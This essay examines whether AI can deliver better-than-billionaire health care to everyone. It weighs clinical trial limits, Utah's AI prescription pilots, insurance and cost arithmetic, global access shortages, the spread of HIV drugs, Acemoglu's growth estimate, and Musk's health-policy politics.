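AI already seems to be producing ideas faster than scientists can test them. In September 2026, Codreanu and colleagues published *AI in Science: Early Insights*, a Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. But about 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and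 checking.

The survey covers science in general and relies on what people said about their own work, so we can't use it to measure how much drug development has slowed or sped up. A longer list of ideas isn't necessarily bad if AI can also pick out the best ones. But in medicine the last test is a trial in people, which takes longer than most laboratory experiments.

Amodei replies that trials are slow largely because most drugs don't work very well. Suppose half of the patients with a disease die within two years. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drug that lowers the death rate to 40 percent, researchers would need about 385 patients in each group. If the drug lowered it to 10 percent, they would need only around 20.

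Some new treatments have moved quickly from the first human tests to public use. In the first trial of the leukemia drug imatinib, which began in 1998, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients on higher doses. The FDA approved the drug in May 2001, less than three years after the trial began. Pfizer and BioNTech first tested their Covid-19 vaccine in people in the spring of 2020, and it had emergency authorization in the United States by December. The companies saved time by overlapping the trial phases and manufacturing doses before they knew the result. The virus was also so common that a trial with more than 43,000 people soon had enough infections to compare the vaccine and placebo groups.

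Some delays would remain even if a drug were very effective. If the drug killed one patient in 1,000, a trial with 40 people would almost certainly miss the danger, and researchers would need about 3,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one death. People dying of ALS may reasonably accept that risk, but healthy people who want to prevent a disease probably shouldn't. Prevention also takes a long time to test. If a drug stopped Alzheimer's from developing in 50-year-olds, it could take 20 years to see that fewer of them than usual had lost their memories.

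Researchers can shorten the wait by measuring an early sign of the disease instead, such as a protein in the blood. But a drug may improve the sign without helping the patient. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab for Alzheimer's because it cleared amyloid from the brain, although only one of two large trials had found that it slowed patients' decline. Its maker, Biogen, abandoned the drug in 2024.

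### Simulated patients

Another reply is that AI could test drugs on simulated patients. Nobody has anything close to a complete simulation of the body, which would let researchers try a million drugs in a day and give people only the best one. Current software can predict a protein's shape and how tightly a molecule will bind to it, but rentosertib's effects on the liver also depend on how a patient's body breaks the drug down and what else the patient takes.

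Researchers would also have to check a simulation's predictions against what happened to real patients, including patients on new kinds of drugs, for whom the predictions would most likely be wrong. So the first simulated trials would need real trials alongside them. If the predictions were right many times in a row, regulators might gradually ask for less evidence from people. The FDA took a similar step in April 2025, when it announced a plan to replace some animal tests with computer models and lab-grown human tissue.

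More limited simulations can already make trials smaller. Software can use a patient's age, test results and history to predict how the disease would progress without the new drug. Researchers then compare each patient's actual result with the prediction, which removes some of the natural variation between people. If the correlation between the predictions and the results is r, the trial needs only 1 − r² times as many patients. A correlation of 0.5 would cut a trial of 1,000 people to 750. That saves money and makes recruitment quicker, but each patient still has to take the drug for as long.

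### Proofs and patients

AI's mathematical results in 2026 make Amodei's forecast more believable in one respect. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which is about how sharply waves can focus and had gone unproved since 1991. Biology may contain overlooked ideas of this kind. Amodei's example is the gene-editing tool CRISPR, which began as part of bacteria's immune systems. Scientists knew about it in the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize that they could use it to edit genes. A model that had read every paper in biology might make such a connection much sooner.

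As with surgery, though, answers take much longer to check than in mathematics. OpenAI had the wave proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, one day after the models found it, but rentosertib's phase 3 trial will take more than a year. Unlike mathematicians, biologists also often start without all the information they need to solve a problem. No amount of reasoning can determine how a new drug will affect the liver if the answer depends on a chemical reaction that nobody has measured.

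Some problems in biology are more like mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of proteins from about 170,000 shapes that scientists had worked out in the laboratory, and its predictions proved accurate in a regular contest whose answers had not been published. AI should make the fastest progress where researchers have many correct answers to learn from and a quick way to check new ones. They have neither for ALS and Alzheimer's, because very few treatments have worked and each new trial takes a year or more.

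## Would better care reach everyone?

A drug that stopped Alzheimer's disease would make Musk's claim true only for the people who got it. The reporter who interrupted him at the White House was thinking of people without jobs, who might not be able to pay. Even people who could pay might not get care, because governments have to allow machines to practice medicine, and billions of people live where drugs, scanners or reliable electricity are scarce.

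### Permission to practice

American regulators treat medical software differently depending on whether it advises a doctor or makes the decision itself. Since 2016, federal law has exempted some software that only makes recommendations to health professionals, if they can check the reasons themselves. Software that diagnoses a patient without a doctor is a medical device, and its maker needs authorization from the FDA. The agency first authorized such a system in 2018, for the same kind of diabetic eye screening as in the trial of 900 people.

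General chatbots such as ChatGPT mostly avoid these rules, because their makers offer them as sources of information and leave the decisions to the user. A chatbot can tell a woman that she probably has a bladder infection and name the usual antibiotic, but a pharmacy won't give her the drug without a prescription from a licensed practitioner. The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let an AI system count as a licensed practitioner if the FDA authorized it and the state agreed.

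Some states now restrict AI therapy. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from providing therapy through AI and barred therapists from letting it make treatment decisions, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists can still use it for scheduling and notes. Nevada passed a similar law that year. A company couldn't offer Dartmouth's chatbot as a therapist in Illinois, even though people who used it had a greater reduction in symptoms than people on a waiting list. Such a ban may protect people who would see a good therapist instead, but it could harm those left with no care at all. It also does little to stop people from discussing their depression with an ordinary chatbot that nobody designed or tested for therapy.

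### Utah's prescription trial

Utah has gone unusually far in letting AI make medical decisions. A state office can agree to suspend some rules for a company for one to three years, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. In January 2026, the company Doctronic began using AI to renew prescriptions under such an agreement. State and federal laws don't technically allow this, the Associated Press reported in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah waived its requirements and the FDA signaled that it didn't plan to intervene.

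The AI can renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already written it. It can't start a new drug, change a treatment or handle addictive drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The trial covers 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, and doctors must review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients (*Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals*, 2026). If the results are good enough, the state plans to reduce that review in stages.

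The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) objected in April that the state had not consulted it, and recommended suspending the program immediately. It warned that patients who keep renewing a prescription without an assessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a doctor was still reviewing every refill. That was a good answer for the first phase, but the board's warning applies mainly to the later phases, when the AI will renew some prescriptions by itself.

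*Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) reports that, in the early data, reviewing doctors agreed with the AI in 91 percent of cases at first and in 97 percent after a second review. Slides from the State of Utah report that doctors agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. The AI tended to be too cautious. In the spring, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but it had no robust evidence that the program was helping patients.

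Utah set a higher standard in an agreement with a second company, Legion Health. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must review the AI's first 250 decisions before the prescriptions go out and agree with more than 98 percent of them. They review the next 1,000 afterward and must agree with more than 99 percent. That allows at most four disagreements in the first group and nine in the second. But even a perfect record wouldn't rule out rare dangers. If one renewal in 2,000 caused serious harm, a group of 1,250 patients would more likely than not include no such case. At the same rate, about 500 people would be harmed across a million renewals.

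In October the state went beyond renewals and approved an AI system from Nolla Health that can write a patient's first prescription for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month and has three stages of review by doctors (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). It was one of three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

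These services could help a patient who runs out of blood pressure pills because the next appointment is two months away. They would add little to Musk's own care, since a concierge doctor can renew a prescription in minutes. Utah has only about 1 percent of the American population, and other states and countries would have to decide for themselves whether to allow them. Countries with very few doctors may have more reason to do so, because many of their patients have no doctor to see instead.

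### Who pays for a mistake?

A doctor who signs a prescription is normally responsible if it is a mistake. Michelle Mello, a professor of health law, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that it is unclear whether a company whose AI writes the prescription would be equally responsible. Courts haven't settled this, mainly because few patients have brought such cases. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance for its AI. Under Utah's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), patients who suffer physical harm can still seek compensation under any law that the state hasn't waived.

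The outcome of a lawsuit could depend on whether a court treats the AI as a doctor or as a product. A patient who sues a doctor must usually show that a competent doctor would have acted differently, while one who sues a manufacturer must usually show that the product was defective. A defect could be difficult to prove in a language model, because even its developers often can't explain why it gave a particular answer.

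Insuring AI could also be harder than insuring doctors, whose mistakes are mostly unrelated. If 1 percent of doctors made a costly error each year, an insurer with 10,000 doctors could expect about 100 claims a year and set its prices accordingly. If one AI system did all of their work, a bad update could lead to thousands of claims in a week. The AI company could at least correct the error everywhere at once, and the threat of liability would give it a strong reason to test each update.

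### Insurance and jobs

Job-based insurance covered 53.8 percent of Americans for at least part of 2024, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Health Insurance Coverage in the United States*. Employers pay most of the premium, so losing a job can make the same insurance much more expensive. In 2025, the average plan for a single worker cost $9,325 a year, of which the worker paid $1,440. People who lose their jobs can often keep the plan for 18 months, but they may have to pay the full premium plus a 2 percent fee. At that rate, the average worker's payment would rise from $120 a month to about $790.

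The reporter was therefore right that mass unemployment could cut people off from care. But having a job doesn't guarantee insurance. About 16 million American workers had no insurance at any point in 2025, and they made up more than 60 percent of all uninsured people, according to *10% of US workers had no health insurance in 2025* (Emerson, 2026). Musk answered that jobs will change, as they always have, but a new job may not come with insurance.

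Insurance coverage seems to have gotten worse in 2026. Extra government subsidies for Affordable Care Act (ACA) plans expired at the start of the year, and enrollment fell from 22.1 million to 19.2 million, according to *ACA Marketplace Enrollment Is Down By 3 Million* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research group. Many of those who left found other insurance, but 9 percent of people who had ACA plans in 2025 told a KFF poll they had become uninsured, which would be about two million people (*How Has ACA Marketplace Enrollment Changed Across States in 2026?*).

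National surveys differ on how much the number of uninsured people has risen. Briones and Cohen (2026), in *Health Insurance Coverage*, estimated that 29.8 million people were uninsured between February and June, compared with 28.0 million in 2025, but the difference could be due to chance. A Commonwealth Fund survey found a clearer increase in the uninsured share of adults aged 19 to 64, from 8.9 percent in 2024 to 11.2 percent in 2026, according to Steinzor (2026), in *Uninsured Rate Rises to 11.2% as Coverage Erodes Before Medicaid Cuts*. Those figures leave out children and older people and compare 2026 with 2024 rather than 2025, so both surveys could be right. Half of the working-age adults said they had gone without needed care because of the cost, so many people with insurance did too.

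More people are likely to lose coverage. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that changes to Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, could leave 10 million more people uninsured over a decade, according to Fortune (2026). These losses have little to do with how good AI is. Congress could have extended the subsidies without any new technology, and a better diagnostic model won't restore them.

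### If half of doctors' services were free

The United States spent $5.3 trillion on health care in 2024, or $15,474 per person, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Stanciuc cites Peterson-KFF's figure of $14,775 and notes that it is almost twice the average in comparable rich countries. Peterson-KFF probably left out American investment in medical research, buildings and equipment, which is about the size of the gap between the two figures.

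Suppose AI made half of all doctors' services free. Physician and clinical services made up 21 percent of US health spending in 2024, according to CMS's *National Health Expenditures 2024 Highlights*, so total spending would fall by 10.5 percent, or about $555 billion. Spending per person would fall by about $1,600, to roughly $13,850. But total spending grew by 7.2 percent in 2024, and at that rate it would return to its old level in about 19 months.

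Even this example overstates the savings, because the category includes outpatient clinics and laboratories. *National health expenditures, 2024* (Hardiman, 2026) puts physician services alone at 15.7 percent of health spending, so making half of them free would cut the total by less than 8 percent. Much of that money pays for nurses, rent and equipment rather than doctors' time.

Musk also expects robots to do physical work, which would save more. The table uses Hardiman's figures to apply the same assumption to other kinds of care.

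| Type of care | Share of spending | Cut in the total if half were free |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 31.0% | 15.5% |
| Physician and clinical services | 21.0% | 10.5% |
| Retail prescription drugs | 8.8% | 4.4% |
| Nursing homes and home care | 7.4% | 3.7% |

If half of everything in the table were free, the total would fall by about 34 percent, to roughly $10,200 per person. American care would still cost more than care in most rich countries does today.

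The example leaves out how doctors' decisions affect the rest of the bill. An AI that ordered fewer useless scans or kept people with diabetes out of the hospital would save money in other categories. An AI could also raise spending by finding more disease to treat, as in the Swedish breast screening trial. And if each visit cost less, people would probably make more of them, which would reduce the savings but might make many patients healthier.

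The numbers are much worse for the world as a whole. Economic output per person was roughly $14,000 in 2024, less than the United States spent per person on health care alone. Giving everyone average American care at American prices would cost more than the world's entire output, and Musk promised better care than a billionaire gets. Care costs less in other countries, but even at half the American price it would take more than half of the world's output. His claim can therefore come true only if prices fall dramatically, output grows dramatically, or both.

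### What a chatbot can't replace

About 4.6 billion people, more than half the world's population, lacked full access to essential health services in the latest count by the World Health Organization (WHO) and the World Bank, published in December 2025. Most of them get some care. For example, the count includes people who can see a nurse but can't get treatment for high blood pressure. The two organizations also estimated that 2.1 billion people faced financial hardship from paying for care.

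AI could help most with the shortage of trained medical staff. The WHO expects the world to be short of about 11 million health workers by 2030, mainly in poorer countries. In a village that a doctor visits once a month, a good model on a phone could answer questions at any hour and help a nurse make decisions that now require a doctor. But about 2.2 billion people were still offline in 2025, including many of those with the least access to doctors.

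A chatbot might recognize a child's severe pneumonia from the mother's description and tell her to go to a clinic at once. The clinic needs antibiotics and may need oxygen, and without them even a perfect diagnosis won't save the child. Many oxygen machines run on electricity, and the WHO and its partners estimated in 2023 that close to a billion people in poorer countries depend on health facilities with unreliable power or none. The Kenyan clinics had a milder version of this problem, because most patients who learned they had high blood pressure didn't start treatment.

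Other shortages are just as widespread. A *Lancet* commission estimated in 2021 that almost half of the world's people have little or no access to diagnostic tests and scans. Another estimated in 2015 that five billion people couldn't get safe and affordable surgery when they needed it. An Optimus robot that could perform surgery would help those people only where the other supplies for surgery were available too.

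### How HIV drugs spread

Effective combinations of HIV drugs became available in 1996, and in rich countries they soon turned a fatal infection into a manageable one. They cost more than $10,000 a year per patient. Most people with HIV lived in Africa and could not afford them. In February 2001, the Indian company Cipla offered to supply a three-drug combination to Doctors Without Borders for $350 a year per patient. India did not then grant patents on medicines themselves, so Cipla could legally copy other companies' drugs.

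The price had fallen by more than 96 percent, but at the end of 2003 only about 400,000 people in poor and middle-income countries were getting treatment. Even $350 a year was more than many governments spent on each person's health. Treatment spread much faster once international donors paid for it. The Global Fund, which pools money from many governments, began work in 2002, and President George W. Bush announced the American program PEPFAR in 2003. Competition among manufacturers pushed prices down further, to below $45 a year by 2023.

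Treatment also had to become simpler. Manufacturers combined several drugs in one pill, and nurses took over work that only doctors had done. Political decisions could still block treatment. South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, questioned whether HIV caused AIDS, and his government delayed treatment in public clinics. Harvard researchers later estimated that the delay led to more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005.

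By the end of 2024, 31.6 million of the 40.8 million people with HIV, about 77 percent, were on treatment. Reaching that share took 28 years, even though the pills are easy to transport and patients can take them at home. A robotic operating room would be much harder to deliver.

Medical advice can spread much faster than pills, since anyone with a phone and a connection can already use a chatbot. But low cost alone doesn't ensure that people get even simple treatments. Oral rehydration salts, which prevent deaths from diarrhea, cost well under a dollar, and doctors have known since the late 1960s that they work. Yet fewer than half of the world's children with diarrhea get them. In a 2024 study in India, Zachary Wagner and colleagues found that the main reason was that health providers often didn't recommend the salts, wrongly assuming that patients didn't want them. Price and supply mattered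 less. AI could fix that kind of failure cheaply by giving every parent the right advice.

### When care costs almost nothing

Musk could reply that all these obstacles come from care being expensive. Nobody needs insurance to use a search engine, and a farmer in Kenya can use the same one as a billionaire. Mobile phones reached most of the world without a Global Fund, because companies kept making them cheaper until poor people could buy them. If robots built the clinics, made the drugs and scanners, installed the solar panels and delivered everything, the cost of care might fall toward the cost of materials and energy.

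At that point, distribution would hardly matter, because even small amounts of aid would be enough. Suppose excellent care cost $40 per person a year, slightly less than HIV drugs cost in 2023. Treating all 4.6 billion people who now lack essential services would cost $184 billion a year, or about 3.5 percent of what the United States spends on health. A few rich governments, or several people at the White House lunch, could pay for much of it.

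This argument is right about where prices will end up, if robots ever become that capable. It gives much less reason to expect them to fall that far soon, since one scarce part of a treatment can keep the whole treatment expensive. Robots can't make a kidney for transplant, for example, unless scientists first learn to grow one. Companies may also charge far more than a treatment costs to provide. The discoverers of insulin sold their patent rights in the 1920s for a dollar each, but a century later a vial of one common modern version had a list price of about $275 in the United States. Its maker cut the price by 70 percent in 2023, after years of political pressure. The company that makes the best surgical robot might also keep its prices high until it had competitors.

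The period before abundance could also be long. Output per person worldwide would have to grow about sixfold to reach the present American level. That would take around 90 years at 2 percent annual growth, or ten at 20 percent, a rate no large economy has ever sustained. Musk expects that robots building other robots will make such growth possible, but until they do, somebody has to decide who gets care first.

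### Acemoglu's 1 percent

Daron Acemoglu expects far less growth from AI. His estimate that it will lift the economy by only about 1 percent by 2035, which Kanchwala cites against Musk, comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he published in 2024. The core of it is a multiplication:

productivity gain = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu started from estimates that AI could affect about 20 percent of the work in the American economy, and that companies could profitably automate about 23 percent of that work within ten years. That comes to about 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments with language models suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of the labor cost of a task. Since labor is only about half of the total cost, the overall saving is about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about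 0.66 percent over ten years. The economy would grow somewhat more than that, because companies would also invest more.

The method is reasonable for small changes, but some of its inputs are badly out of date. The 23 percent figure came from a study of computer vision, and the experiments on labor savings tested how early chatbots helped people with work such as writing and customer service. AI systems now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If AI took over half of all tasks and saved 80 percent of their labor costs, the same formula would give a gain of about 21 percent. Acemoglu also left out most of the benefit from new scientific discoveries, which matter most for diseases nobody can treat today.

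Acemoglu could answer that companies adopt technology slowly, and that an AI able to do a task doesn't save money until someone reorganizes the work around it. The Kenyan clinics are a small example, because the AI's warnings were usually sound but clinical officers often didn't follow them. His 1 percent now looks much too low as a forecast of what AI can do, but even a gain of 21 percent is far short of sixfold growth. Musk's prediction requires AI to make and deliver physical goods, but its largest advances so far have been in work done on computers.

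### Who would pay the universal high income?

Growth would also have to reach people who own no robots. Musk has never explained in detail how a universal high income would work. He suggested on Diamandis's podcast that governments could simply issue people money, but that doesn't solve the problem for poor countries. The American government could tax robot companies or take shares in them, then send every citizen a check. Alaska already pays its residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil money. But a government in a poor country can't tax a robot factory in California. If it printed money instead, its citizens could buy imported robots and drugs only if foreign sellers accepted the currency.

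A high cash income also wouldn't replace health insurance. In the United States, about 5 percent of people account for roughly half of health spending in any year. Average spending is $15,474 per person, so that group averages around $155,000 each. If the government gave everyone the average amount in cash, most people would have plenty left over, but someone who needed a new liver would have far too little. People would still need to share the risk through private insurance or a public program, at least until even the most complicated treatments became cheap.

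### Musk and government health care

In the weeks before the White House lunch, Musk's political group, America PAC, ran advertisements against public health insurance. *Elon Musk Endorsed Socialist Healthcare Before Campaigning Against It* (Perez, 2026) reports that the group's ads in Maine claimed Troy Jackson, a Senate candidate, wanted to "put the government in charge of your healthcare". Jackson supports Medicare for All, a plan to insure every American through the government. The group made similar attacks on Sherrod Brown in Ohio and Elaine Luria in Virginia, although neither backs that plan.

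*Democrat, Dark MAGA, Moderate* (Kyrylenko, 2026), an article in a right-wing magazine, puts Musk's total midterm spending at roughly $474 million. *The lie dominating Musk's 2026 political ads* (Legum, Crosby and Sims, 2026) cites a July *New York Times* report that he had authorized America PAC to spend $100 million to $120 million for Republicans. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because Musk could have spent more later or through other groups. Only part of the money went to messages about health insurance, and many of America PAC's ads were about transgender medicine.

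Musk has not always opposed a larger public role in health care. Less than a decade ago, he wrote approvingly on Twitter of government-run, "socialist" health care and said most people supported it, according to Perez. In December 2024, he criticized how much the United States spends on health care administration, but did not endorse a single-payer system (NationofChange, 2024, *Jayapal and Sanders seize on Musk’s critique of US healthcare costs*). His complaint has some basis. Private insurers' overhead, taxes and profits accounted for 5.8 percent of American health spending that year, according to Hardiman, and hospitals and doctors also had billing costs.

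Musk's politics are compatible with his forecast if he expects machines to make care so cheap that nobody needs public insurance. He can also consistently want governments to give people money and leave hospitals and insurance to private companies. Medicare for All would leave most hospitals privately owned, so calling it government-run care confuses paying for treatment with providing it. But if care stays expensive for another 10 or 20 years, many people will depend on public programs to get any benefit from better medicine, and Musk is spending money to defeat candidates who want to expand those programs.

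The conflict is sharper outside the United States. In early 2025, Musk led the Department of Government Efficiency, which helped dismantle USAID, the US foreign aid agency. He boasted on X of "feeding USAID into the wood chipper". The agency delivered a large part of PEPFAR, the program that had helped bring HIV drugs to millions of Africans. Many clinics closed or lost staff, even though the State Department exempted lifesaving HIV treatment from the aid freeze. The pills already existed and cost less than $45 a year, but patients still needed someone to pay for them and hand them out. Cutting waste could in principle have left more money for this.
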